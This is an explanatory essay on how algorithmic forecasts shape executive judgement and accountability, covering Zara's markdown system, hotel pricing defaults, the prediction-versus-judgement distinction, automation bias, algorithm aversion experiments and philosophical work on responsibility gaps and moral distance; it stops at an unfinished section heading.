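# How algorithmic forecasts change executive judgement and accountability in corporate decisions

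## How a forecast becomes a business decision

An algorithmic forecast is a prediction of demand, price, risk or another business quantity that software computes from data. The software may apply a simple statistical rule, such as a weighted average of recent sales, use machine learning to fit a far more flexible rule to past examples, or be a language model. Companies use these forecasts to decide what to buy, what to charge, how much to stock and when to trade. Fildes and Goodwin, in *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems*, list purchasing, transport, stock control, staff scheduling, production and cash-flow planning among the decisions that depend on a demand forecast in an ordinary supply-chain company.

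This reliance on forecasts raises three questions. How does working with forecasts every day affect managers' judgement? Does working through numbers distance them from the customers, tenants, employees and others their decisions affect? And who is accountable when a decision goes wrong? Looking closely at the steps between forecast and decision helps answer these questions, because people make choices at more of those steps than the phrase "algorithmic decision" suggests.

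### From data to consequence

At the end of each season, the Spanish fashion retailer Zara holds a clearance sale of ten to twelve weeks. One manager per country decides the markdowns, usually every week. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) describes the system that Zara adopted in 2008 to help them. The software forecasts demand, and an optimisation program then uses the forecast to search for the prices that would bring in the most revenue within the company's rules. For example, a price may not rise during the sale, and basic tops that shared a price in the regular season must be marked down together. Each week the country manager sees a recommended price for every category of goods and the revenue it is expected to bring in. The manager may overrule the price, and the system then recomputes the revenue. The shops apply the final price, and the program runs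 again the following week.

The manager's decision to accept or reject a recommended price is the visible human decision, but someone at Zara had also chosen to maximise revenue. The managers' old rule of thumb aimed to clear the stock before the sale ended, and the prices that bring in the most revenue can leave some of it unsold. The final price also limits what the company can learn, because it records sales only at the price the manager chose and can't observe what would have sold at the one she rejected.

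### Advice, defaults and delegated action

A forecasting system can advise a manager, set a default that the manager may change, or act within limits that people set beforehand.

A sales forecast is the everyday case of advice. The pharmaceutical company that Fildes and Goodwin studied forecast demand two months ahead for about 350 stock items, to suit the production planning of its manufacturers. A logistics manager first cleaned the sales history, correcting for periods when the company had run out of stock, since sales then understate demand. The software extrapolated the cleaned series into a baseline forecast. At a review meeting, managers adjusted that baseline for market intelligence, meaning what they knew about their customers and competitors, and settled the final number. (In practice the stages ran together. Market intelligence crept into the baseline, and people at the meeting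 argued from recent sales patterns that the software had already used.)

When a system's output is the default, it takes effect with little or no action, and choosing anything else takes more work. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) studied nine hotels that buy recommended room prices from a revenue-management company. The hotel manager logs in and sees the current and recommended prices for each room. The manager can accept a set of recommendations with one click, but has to open further screens and type in any other price.

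Garcia and colleagues model how much effort each option takes the person who sets a hotel's prices. Leaving the old price alone takes none. With a little attention, she can recall what she readily knows, for instance that the hotel's chef is on leave, and then copy the recommendation. Setting a price of her own takes further thought. She keeps the formal right to decide throughout, but Garcia and colleagues place what economists call real authority with the machine, because processing the information takes the machine almost no effort and takes her a great deal.

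A trading system usually acts by itself within limits. Its owners decide in advance what it may trade, how large an order or a holding may grow and what loss should shut it down. Inside those limits the software turns a price forecast into orders faster than anyone could approve them, so people exercise judgement by setting the limits and deciding whether to stop the system. Garcia and colleagues note that some pricing firms sell a similar arrangement, in which the algorithm changes prices directly within an agreed range and a person must approve anything outside it. A sensible ceiling and floor would have stopped two failures of unsupervised pricing described by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca. One raised the price of a textbook to $23 million, and the other put thousands of products on sale for a penny, with losses of up to £100,000 for many small sellers.

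A system's role in practice may differ from the firm's official description of it. At the start of Zara's winter 2010 clearance, a country manager had hundreds of prices to set every week, too many to give each one much thought. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) makes the general point that people without the time, context or skill to assess a prepared decision may rubber-stamp it. Some legal rules treat fully and partly automated decisions differently, but many of the risks are similar.

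### What a forecast leaves open

A forecast gives the likelihood of each outcome. A decision also needs the value of each outcome, and in particular the costs of being wrong. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, reserve the word "judgement" for the work of finding those values. Write $x$ for an action, $\theta$ for the uncertain state of the world, $s$ for the prediction and $u(x,\theta)$ for the payoff from the action in that state. The decision-maker then solves

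$$\max_x \int u(x,\theta)\, dF(\theta \mid s),$$

where $F(\theta \mid s)$ is the probability distribution over states once the prediction is in. Better software sharpens $F$. It does nothing to $u$.

Their example is credit-card fraud. A bank that knew for certain whether a transaction was fraudulent would know whether to approve it. A bank that has only a probability must also know how much it would lose by approving a fraud and by turning away an honest customer. A better fraud score doesn't remove the need for those two figures unless it gives the bank certainty.

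In the model, working out $u$ takes time and effort, and only people can do it. A firm that uses a language model's suggestion of what a lost customer is worth has still adopted that value as its own, so the distinction between prediction and judgement holds even though the second assumption now looks dated. The model's main result is that prediction and judgement make each other more valuable as long as judgement is not too difficult. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by the same economists, adds that people will hand some decisions to machines even where human input would have improved them.

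Managers use "judgement" more loosely. A planner who raises the forecast because she knows about next month's sales promotion would say she has used her judgement, though in this scheme she has improved the prediction. Both senses matter in what follows, and a manager can be good at one and neglect the other.

### The same forecast, two different orders

A stock order illustrates the difference between a forecast and a decision. A shop must order a seasonal product once, before it knows demand. The forecast is a normal distribution with a mean of 1,000 units and a standard deviation of 200, so there is about a two-in-three chance that demand will be between 800 and 1,200. Each sale earns 6 and each unsold unit loses 2.

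Consider the last unit in an order of size $q$. With probability $1-F(q)$ demand is high enough to sell it, and it earns 6. With probability $F(q)$ it stays on the shelf and loses 2. Adding units pays as long as $6(1-F(q))$ is larger than $2F(q)$, so the best order is the one at which the two are equal:

$$F(q^*) = \frac{6}{6+2} = 0.75.$$

The shop should order enough to meet demand with 75% probability. If demand is normally distributed with a mean of 1,000 units and a standard deviation of 200, the order should be $1{,}000 + 0.674 \times 200$, or about 1,135 units. This is more than the shop expects to sell because a missed sale costs it three times as much as a leftover unit.

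Now suppose each leftover unit also costs outsiders 4, perhaps because the town has to dispose of it. If the firm counts that cost, a leftover costs 6 in all and the share becomes $6/(6+6) = 0.5$. The best order is then 1,000, even though the forecast is the same.

The shop can expect about 165 leftover units from the larger order and about 80 from the smaller. By choosing the smaller it would give up roughly 130 of an expected profit of about 5,490, and it would spare outsiders roughly 340. Whether it ought to do so is a question of ethics or of regulation, and no forecast can settle it. But a system that leaves out the outside cost has set that cost to zero. Nobody need have chosen zero. The cost may simply have had no column in the company's data, and a manager who sees "order 1,135" on a screen has nothing in front of her to suggest that the town exists. (Moral distance is the usual name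 for the loss of felt concern for people who are remote, unseen or present only as numbers.)

### Overrides and two opposite errors

An override is a person's change to a forecast, or to the decision that a system derives from it. For example, a manager might cut the order from 1,135 to 1,000. The log will record the cut but not her reason. She may have considered the harm to the town, or heard that a rival is about to drop its price. She may also have mistaken the mean of the forecast for the right order. Managers do make mistakes when choosing order quantities. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite earlier research in which managers departed from the most profitable order to reduce the mismatch they would later see between stock and demand.

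So whether an override is justified depends on the reason for it. According to the forecasting literature that Fildes and Goodwin review, managers should adjust a statistical forecast only when they have important information about coming events that the method lacks, and they should record their reasons. Many companies do not meet this fairly strict standard.

Automation bias means following a system's output, or missing what it fails to flag, when other available information should have prompted a check. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring, quotes a formal definition that separates commission errors from omission errors. A planner who orders 1,135 units after reading that the manufacturer has recalled the product makes a commission error. If she never learns of the recall because she relies on the dashboard to alert her and it doesn't, she makes an omission error. Following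 a forecast that turns out to be wrong is not automation bias if she had no reason to doubt it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, finds that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability, so a rate measured in one workplace cannot easily be applied to another.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer a human forecast to an algorithm's, even when the algorithm is known to be more accurate. It typically appears after people see the algorithm err. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) uses "algorithm appreciation" for the opposite tendency, in which people follow identical advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm than from a person.

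Researchers do not always measure what these definitions describe. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared a sample from the United States Military Academy with the general public, coded following incorrect advice as automation bias and rejecting correct advice as algorithm aversion. Rejecting correct advice was far more common in both samples, at about 45 and 44 per cent, compared with 9 and 4 per cent for following incorrect advice. This is weaker evidence of aversion to algorithms than the label implies, because somebody who rejects correct advice may just trust her own first answer and might have rejected the same advice from a colleague. The paper acknowledges that its measure of aversion is narrow.

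### Responsibility, accountability and liability

In everyday speech, people use "responsibility", "accountability" and "liability" almost interchangeably. Here, responsibility concerns who brought about an outcome, accountability who must explain it and face the consequences, and liability who must pay for it under the law.

Suppose the shop orders 1,135 units, demand is only 800, and the town is left with the waste. An analyst had left the disposal cost out of the model, a planner had clicked to accept the order, and a director had approved the system two years earlier. All three share responsibility because each contributed to the outcome. If the board calls in only the director to explain, she alone is accountable, even though she never saw the order. If the town can recover its costs, it may well recover them from the company, which would then be liable whatever the board thinks of the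 director.

Large firms separated these things long before they had forecasting software. The software gives people something convenient to attribute the decision to. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* notes that people may follow a computer's advice partly to reduce their own responsibility. When the system only advises, investigators can question the planner or the people at the meeting about the order. If it acts on its own within limits, they have to start with the people who set those limits, perhaps years before, and those who were supposed to be monitoring it.

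### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can explain how and under what conditions a forecast might weaken judgement or make it unclear who is accountable, but it cannot show how often this happens. Controlled experiments can establish cause because the researcher decides who gets which version of a system. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), for example, compares people who can override a pricing algorithm after adopting it with people who cannot. The usual worry about such experiments is that participants have little at stake and no career to protect.

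Field data record what managers did in their real jobs, often for very large numbers of managers, but not why they did it. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca acknowledge that when a manager's price matches the recommendation, they cannot tell whether the system persuaded her or she already had that price in mind. Studies inside firms reveal more about managers' reasons, because researchers sit in on meetings and interview the people involved, but they cover only one company or a handful.

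Surveys reach many more firms than case studies but depend on what respondents choose to report, so it helps to have both. *Against Your Better Judgment?* combined a survey of 149 forecasters with four case studies. Fildes and Goodwin report that nearly 64 per cent of forecasters in a 2007 survey said they documented their reasons for adjusting forecasts, but researchers who studied companies directly found many of the reasons written in unintelligible shorthand.

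Enforcement and court records can show in detail how a failure happened, sometimes minute by minute, using documents that no company would give an academic. But they cover only failures that somebody pursued, and a complaint contains allegations that a court may never test. Statutes and judgments establish who must answer for a decision, but the other kinds of evidence are needed to show whether those people do so in practice.

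## What theory says about distance and responsibility

Suppose the finance director of a manufacturing company closes a factory that employs 400 people. A forecasting model gave an 80 per cent chance that orders would fall too low to cover the factory's costs, and her dashboard showed that closing it would save £9 million a year. She has never visited the town. Eighteen months later, orders have risen, the company can't meet them, and most of the workers have taken other jobs or moved away.

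Something with a 20 per cent chance should happen about one time in five, so a single bad result doesn't show that the model was poor or the director careless, even though most people would say that the forecast proved wrong. Philosophers and economists disagree about how relying on a forecast affects someone in her position, and about who ought to answer for the closure. Some of their claims are about what it means to be responsible, while others are about how people behave and can be tested with evidence.

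### Coeckelbergh's argument about distance

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2015) argues in *Money Machines* that financial technologies create epistemic, social and moral distance. Epistemic distance is a lack of knowledge about what one is doing. Social distance means that impersonal relations replace personal ones, and moral distance is a loss of felt concern. In his view, these distances make responsibility harder to exercise and to ascribe. A director who approves a closure without thinking about the workers fails to exercise responsibility, while investigators who can't work out who caused the closure have trouble ascribing it.

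The argument starts from the German sociologist Georg Simmel's view of money, which Coeckelbergh (2015) sets out in a companion article, *Money as Medium and Tool*. Money lets strangers trade across great distances, but to do so it has to take an impersonal form, and the traders no longer need to know each other or care about the goods. Simmel's example is the shareholder who wants a dividend and has no interest in what the company makes. Coeckelbergh extends the point to managers, and treats electronic money, mathematical finance and trading algorithms as later stages of the same development.

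Laid out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Financial technology connects people who are far apart by turning their dealings into numbers.
2. Numbers leave out most of what people would learn about each other by meeting.
3. People who know others only as numbers care less about what happens to them.
4. As trading grows faster and more complex, and machines take over more of it, people lose control of it and stop understanding it.
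5. Responsibility requires control and knowledge.
6. So financial technology makes responsibility harder to exercise and to ascribe.

The claims that numbers omit things and that responsibility requires control and knowledge are conceptual, so philosophers can dispute them but an experiment can't refute them. Much of the argument, however, depends on the psychological claim that people care less about those they know only as numbers. Coeckelbergh states this conditionally, arguing that if Simmel is right to connect physical with moral distance, then global finance makes personal care unlikely.

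The claim that people have lost control is also empirical. In *De schuldige voor de financiële crisis?*, a 2015 interview in the newspaper De Standaard, Coeckelbergh said that algorithms carry out up to 80 per cent of trading in some niches without human intervention, and that people can only pull the plug when something goes wrong. A high share of automated trading doesn't show that people have lost control, because a firm may have set sensible limits beforehand. He also said that many computer scientists have little sense of how their work affects society, which he notices daily in his teaching. He may be right, but his impression of his students is weak evidence about people who work in finance.

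Coeckelbergh makes some of the criticism himself. He objects that Simmel pays little attention to particular settings and treats technology as if it developed by itself. He asks for studies of how people actually work with financial systems, which researchers had already begun in trading rooms. *Mark Coeckelbergh: Money machines* (Reijers, 2015), a review of the book, calls the theory of distancing underdeveloped.

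It is also unclear what the technology should be compared with. Coeckelbergh's *Quantification Machines and Artificial Agents in Global Finance* traces quantification back to ancient times, which implies that a paper ledger also creates distance. A finance director in 1960 would also have seen the factory as a column of figures. A forecast adds to that distance only if it replaces something that would have brought her closer to the factory, such as a visit or a conversation with the plant manager.

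Technology can also reduce distance. Coeckelbergh accepts in *The tragedy of the master* (2015) that a remotely operated machine may bring people into contact with things they could not otherwise reach. A dashboard could show the director how long each employee has worked at the factory and how many similar jobs there are nearby, but most don't. Coeckelbergh told uni:view's *Buchtipp des Monats* that traders' screens never show the harm their trades do elsewhere. Leaving out such information is a choice, which fits his view that people can redirect financial technology.

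### Control, knowledge and the responsibility gap

*Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (Coeckelbergh, 2019) describes the two conditions of responsibility, which go back to Aristotle. The control condition requires that the action start with the person and be voluntary. The knowledge condition requires that she know what she is doing. Aristotle lists things a person may not know, including whom she is acting on and what instrument she is using. Coeckelbergh observes that philosophers often ignore the instrument.

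The finance director meets the control condition fairly easily, because nobody forced her to accept the forecast and she could have asked for another. She knew that she was closing a factory and that the model might be wrong, but she knew little about the workers and nothing about how the model had reached 80 per cent. Whether this ignorance excuses her depends on whether she could have found out more, and she had time to ask.

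Andreas Matthias describes a harder case in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starting from an ordinary rule about machines. Anyone who runs a machine as its manual describes accepts responsibility for the results, but if the machine does something the manual doesn't describe, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case its maker is.

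A machine that keeps learning after it is sold doesn't fit this rule. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, and somebody loses a lot of money. The lift had changed its own settings in use, so its maker could not have predicted the delay. The delay was also not a defect in the usual sense, because a system that learns by trial and error must make some errors. The maker might prove that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible, but that would not help the executive who has already missed the meeting.

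Matthias concludes that nobody deserves the blame in the lift case. It is an example of a responsibility gap, a harm for which, he argues, it would be unjust to hold any person responsible, because nobody had enough control over the system or knowledge of it. He adds that society can't avoid such gaps by simply giving up these machines, because simpler programs can't do the same work.

The argument applies better to a trading system that learns as it trades than to the factory closure, because the forecasting model did not itself close the factory. Many business forecasts also come from fixed formulas that an analyst can check line by line, and Matthias too would hold the programmer responsible for errors in those.

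The director couldn't recompute a forecast drawn from millions of sales, but she didn't need to. She knew that she had a one-in-five chance of being wrong, and she could have kept the building and the machinery for another year. Matthias says that people cannot supervise a machine that has more information than they do. In a footnote he also dismisses statistical knowledge as useless for responsibility, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance does not guarantee against an error. For a business decision this seems too hasty, since how often a forecast misses, and by how much, is a large part of what a manager needs to know before relying on it.

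### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

When many people contribute to a decision, it becomes hard to say who is responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in 1980, when he was writing about public officials.

A sole trader who writes, owns and runs a learning program could face Matthias's responsibility gap even though nobody else is involved. A committee that votes to close a factory based on paper accounts has the problem of many hands but not Matthias's gap, because each member understood and controlled her own vote. The two problems also need different remedies, since good records of who did what and when would help with many hands but would not give anyone control over an unpredictable machine.

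Software makes the older problem of many hands worse. Coeckelbergh (in the 2019 article) speaks of "many things" as well as many hands, because a failure may start in the connection between two components that different people built at different times. Some contributors may also have reason to misrepresent their part. At the manufacturing company, the model's vendor chose the training data, an analyst cleaned the sales history, a planner decided how far ahead to forecast, and the board approved the closure. If the analyst has left and nobody kept her notes, no one may be able to explain why the model predicted a fall in orders.

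In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Elish (2019) describes how human operators take the blame for failures in technological systems over which they had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the operator's expense. Elish discusses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both cases, she argues, public accounts focused on the operators' mistakes and neglected the instruments and automation that had helped to cause them.

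Matthias and Elish could both be right about the same event, since people often blame someone who doesn't deserve it. The finance director is a poor example of a crumple zone because she had authority, time and access to advice. The planner would be a better example if the company dismissed him for passing on a forecast he couldn't check. Zara's country managers, who have hundreds of recommended prices to review each week, would also risk undeserved blame if a bad price led to a scandal.

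### Replies to the responsibility gap

One reply traces responsibility back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may have no control of the car when it crashes, but he chose to drink before driving. Similarly, a company is responsible for the risk it takes when it chooses to use a system that will sometimes err. Matthias concedes part of this. He says the seller of a lift that learns may be responsible for failing to warn buyers of its dangers, though he regards that as a separate point.

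Responsibility for choosing a forecasting model is separate from blame for one particular delay. For most business purposes, though, responsibility for the choice is nearly all that matters, because the company could foresee errors of that kind even if it couldn't foresee this one. Tracing responsibility back to that choice works less well as time passes. If the director's predecessor bought the model six years ago to plan deliveries, he had no reason to expect that someone would use it to close a factory.

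Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further and argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility. He thinks a person is morally answerable for a harm, even if she was not at fault, when she caused it and already had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver kills a child through bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but he would wrong the parents if he said the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an explanation, and perhaps an apology.

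The duty to answer for a harm also does not shrink as more people contribute to it. Kiener gives the case of a self-driving car whose software mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds up. The owner has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet, and the car skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds that the engineer and the owner must each answer for the whole accident, although the strength of each one's obligation may depend on how much each contributed.

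By this standard, the vendor, the analyst, the planner, the director and the board may all have something to answer for. Much depends on what their roles oblige them to guard against. A finance director clearly has to protect the company from losing orders it could have met. The workers and the shareholders are likely to dispute whether her role also obliges her to protect the town, and Kiener's condition doesn't settle it. Answering also need not involve a penalty, since all five could give the workers sincere explanations without anyone losing a bonus.

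Daniel Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that the gap exists. He sees responsibility as a flexible set of practices, which people can adapt to new technology as they have adapted them to other changes. Peter Königs (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps*, objects that believers in gaps haven't made clear when gaps occur, and asks why anyone should worry about them. Matthias's example of a Mars rover gives Königs some support. If a technician loses a rover in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is responsible, society bears the cost, and there is no moral crisis. The factory workers might likewise prefer compensation to having someone to blame. The best answer to Königs is that companies will take less care if they expect no blame, but this is a prediction about behaviour and needs evidence.

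Another proposal is to ensure that somebody can explain the decision. *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence* argues that closing the gap often requires a human decision-maker who has an explanation of the system's recommendation. Coeckelbergh adds that the decision-maker owes an explanation to the people her decision affects, whether or not she needs one herself. Even if the director understood every line of the code, telling the factory workers that "the model gave 80 per cent" would explain only what she expected to happen. They would also want to know why that probability was enough for her to act on, and how much weight she gave to their jobs.

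### Whether algorithms are easier to audit

If Coeckelbergh is right, algorithms make responsibility harder to ascribe. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue nearly the opposite. A manager who turns down a job applicant may not know her own reasons, or may not admit them. An algorithm needs an explicit objective and a definite set of inputs. If the company keeps these, along with the trained model, investigators can change one input, rerun the model and see whether the answer changes.

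At the manufacturing company, reviewers could rerun the forecast without the last three months of sales, which a strike had depressed. They could also read the list of inputs and see that nobody had included the order a large customer was about to place. If the director had closed the factory on instinct, reviewers would have only her recollection, which by then would probably favour her.

Matthias points out that people can test a neural network with sample cases but can't read what it has learned, and that a system which keeps learning changes too quickly to check. Kleinberg and colleagues need only the tests, which can be run on a saved copy of the model even after the system has changed. Their argument therefore depends on the company having saved one. Coeckelbergh, who argues from the other side, likewise regards records that let investigators trace a decision as an important way to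 put responsibility into practice.

A log is more useful for assigning responsibility than for getting people to exercise it. It can't make the director think about the town, and it won't show why she accepted the forecast. It may even help create a crumple zone if it records her click in full but records little about the vendor's choices. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) describes the aim of explainable AI as making it easier to attribute responsibility to those who develop and deploy a system. A log that covered only the last person to use the system would defeat that aim.

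### Sheltering behind a shared model

The philosophers mostly assume that the director relied on the forecast because she believed it. Economists have suggested another motive. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein model managers who imitate each other to protect their reputations. They assume that skilled managers tend to see the same evidence because it reflects something real, while unskilled managers see unrelated noise. Agreement is therefore a sign of skill, even when the shared judgement turns out to be wrong.

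In a simplified version with invented numbers, two managers make the same kind of decision in turn, and each has an even chance of being skilled. Skilled managers all receive the same signal, which is right 80 per cent of the time. Unskilled managers receive independent signals that are right half the time. Outsiders later learn who was right, and at first they assume that each manager followed her own signal.

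Suppose both managers are wrong. The chance of this is 0.2 if both are skilled, $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$ if only one is, and $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ if neither is. All four pairings are equally likely beforehand, so the chance that the second manager is skilled is

$$\frac{0.2 + 0.1}{0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.25} \approx 0.46.$$

The same method gives the other results:

| Outcome | Chance that the second manager is skilled |
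|---|---|
| Both right | 65% |
| Only the second manager right | 53% |
| Both wrong | 46% |
| Only the second manager wrong | 13% |

Her reputation, which started at 50 per cent, falls only slightly if she and the first manager fail together, but failing alone ruins it. Suppose her signal contradicts his choice. The two signals are equally reliable, so each is equally likely to be right. Yet her reputation will average about 56 per cent if she copies him and 33 per cent if she follows her own signal. If she had further evidence that outsiders couldn't see, she would have to be about 88 per cent sure that he was wrong before contradicting him would be better for her reputation than copying him.

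Forecasting software that several competitors rent could take the place of the first manager in Scharfstein and Stein's model, though they did not have software in mind. If the finance director closes the factory along with the rest of the industry and demand recovers, she shares the mistake with everyone else, whereas the mistake is hers alone if she keeps it open against the forecast and demand falls. The board might know that the companies agree only because they rent the same software. Their agreement would then be little evidence of anyone's skill, but the shared failure would also reflect more on the vendor than on her.

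This motive differs from automation bias because a manager might follow the forecast while privately expecting it to be wrong. It also differs from moral distance because she might care a good deal about the workers and still close the factory to protect her career.

### Predictions that data could test

Kiener's thesis is almost entirely about questions that no data can answer, such as whether the director deserves blame or what she owes to the workers. The other positions include claims about behaviour that experiments, company records or legal cases could support or undermine.

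| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers create moral distance | People who see those affected only as figures choose more harmful options than people who also see who they are | The choices are the same, or paper accounts have as much effect as software |
| Delegation leads to a loss of control | When automated systems fail, the people in charge cannot understand or stop them in time | Somebody received a clear warning and had the means to stop the system |
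| Lack of blame makes companies careless | Managers take greater risks with other people's interests when they can attribute the result to a machine | Managers take the same care whoever or whatever makes the final choice |
| Operators become moral crumple zones | Penalties fall on the nearest operator even when others chose the design and the limits | Penalties fall mainly on the company or on those who approved the system |
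| Algorithms are easier to audit | Investigators can reconstruct automated decisions more fully than comparable human ones | Companies have not kept the model or the data, or the dispute turns on people's unrecorded reasons |
| Managers shelter behind shared models | Managers with private evidence against a forecast follow it more often when competitors use it and outsiders are watching | They follow it equally often when nobody will learn what they chose |

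## Experiments on how forecasts change estimates and confidence

Suppose a planner expects to sell 100 units next month. Her software forecasts 140, and she settles on 130. Psychologists reproduce this situation in the laboratory by asking people for an estimate, giving them advice and then asking for a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the gap between the first estimate and the advice that the person closes:

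$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{first}}{\text{advice} - \text{first}} = \frac{130-100}{140-100} = 0.75.$$

Ignoring the forecast would give a weight of 0, and copying it a weight of 1.

A high weight isn't good in itself. How far the planner ought to move depends on how accurate she and the software are. If neither tends to aim too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is

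$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_f^2},$$

where $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of the planner's errors and $\sigma_f$ that of the forecast's. Two equally accurate sources deserve equal weight, so $w^*$ is 0.5. If her errors have a standard deviation of 20 units and the software's have one of 10, it is $400/(400+100) = 0.8$, and her 0.75 was about right. Most people move much less than this. In the earlier research that Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, review, people typically went 30 to 35 per cent of the way towards another person's advice when they should have gone halfway.

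### Losing confidence in a model after seeing it err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with a total of 2,367 participants. They chose between a statistical model and a human forecaster, and their choice affected how much money they could earn. The studies did not measure the weight of advice.

In the first study, 361 people at a university laboratory acted as business school admissions officers. They predicted how real past students had done compared with their classmates, using the same information as the model, such as test scores and interview quality. Before the paid round, one group watched the model make 15 predictions and learned the true result each time. Another group made 15 predictions of their own with the same feedback, a third saw both sets, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus for the next ten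 students would depend on their own predictions or the model's.

Participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by using the model's predictions and $1.38 by using their own. Yet those who had watched the model make predictions were less likely to choose it. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.0 among participants who had seen no predictions and 2.5 among those who had watched only the model. Seeing their own mistakes did not reliably lower participants' confidence in themselves, although those mistakes were larger than the model's.

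Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when people chose between the model and another participant, and when they ranked American states by airline traffic, a task in which human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 741 people saw how both the model and the human performed, and as a group they were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 610 of them had seen it do better.

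The name "algorithm aversion" may suggest a stronger aversion than the researchers found. In the largest study, many people thought the model was more likely than they were to rank a state exactly right. Within this group, most of those who had seen the model err still chose it (55 per cent, compared with 63 per cent of those who hadn't).

Disappointment alone can't explain why participants in that study lost confidence only in the model. Those who had seen no predictions expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it got about 6. But they also expected to get 17 right themselves, and people managed about 2. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people learn more from a model's mistakes than from a person's. Their participants also believed that people improve with practice and learn from their errors better than models do, which would make a human mistake easier to forgive.

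### Preferring an algorithm before seeing any errors

Logg and colleagues gave everyone in an experiment the same advice and changed only its label. In one task, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below his true weight. Some read that the estimate came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both labels were true because the algorithm averaged those guesses. People moved their own guesses further towards the advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. The same happened when people predicted the chart position of pop songs or whom a stranger would find attractive.

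| Task | Participants | Weight of advice, "algorithm" | Weight of advice, "people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a man in a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Position of songs in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, mostly specialists in judgement and decision-making, to predict the result of the attraction task. On average, the researchers expected participants to give human advice 0.14 more weight than algorithmic advice, but participants actually gave algorithmic advice 0.11 more weight.

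People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still give it too little. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that an algorithm had combined 314 people's estimates, and told others that the advice came from one person drawn at random from those 314. Participants moved 34% of the way towards the algorithm's estimate and 24% of the way towards the single person's. Someone who understood the descriptions would have moved nearly all the way towards the algorithm's estimate and halfway towards the person's. Participants therefore underused the algorithm's advice more than the person's.

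### What reconciles the two findings

The two teams mostly studied different situations. Logg's participants had no record of the algorithm's errors. When Dietvorst and colleagues likewise showed groups no predictions, those groups either preferred the model or were indifferent. Logg and colleagues then reused the airline task with 403 people, who saw no track record. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88 per cent chose the model, compared with 66 per cent when the alternative was their own estimate. Some apparent distrust of algorithms therefore comes from people's confidence in their own judgement.

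Professional experience also seems to affect how much people use algorithmic advice. Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 professionals who worked on American national security, many of whom made forecasts as part of their jobs. The public gave more weight to advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, while the professionals gave little weight to advice with either label. The professionals were also less accurate than the public when the advice came from an algorithm, which Logg and colleagues attribute to the professionals' reluctance to use it.

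That last claim has weak support because it depends on only three events. The advice gave a 20 per cent chance that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, and Tesla fell just short. It gave a 12 per cent chance of new sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of that year, and they were imposed on 29 December. It gave a 54 per cent chance that Britain would formally start its exit from the European Union by July 2017, which it did. Logg and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for full confidence in the wrong outcome. Copying the advice would have given an average score of 0.68, while answering "50 per cent" every time would have given 0.50. The professionals may well have been overconfident, but these three questions are a poor test of whether they should have listened to the algorithm.

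A demand planner with ten years in the job has seen her software fail, compares it with her own judgement and considers herself experienced. All three should make her rely on it less. A manager using a new chatbot has not seen it make mistakes, so she is more like the participants who guessed weights from a photograph. No one in these experiments had to justify their choice to a boss, and having to do so could make a real manager rely on a forecast more or less.

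How people respond to a forecast may also depend on its subject. Gertjan Verdickt and Francesco Stradi showed 3,600 Americans predictions for the S&P 500 share index from human analysts, AI systems or both together. According to the University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024), investors preferred human expertise, although people who knew more about AI responded more to its forecasts.

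### Managers, ChatGPT and Nvidia's share price

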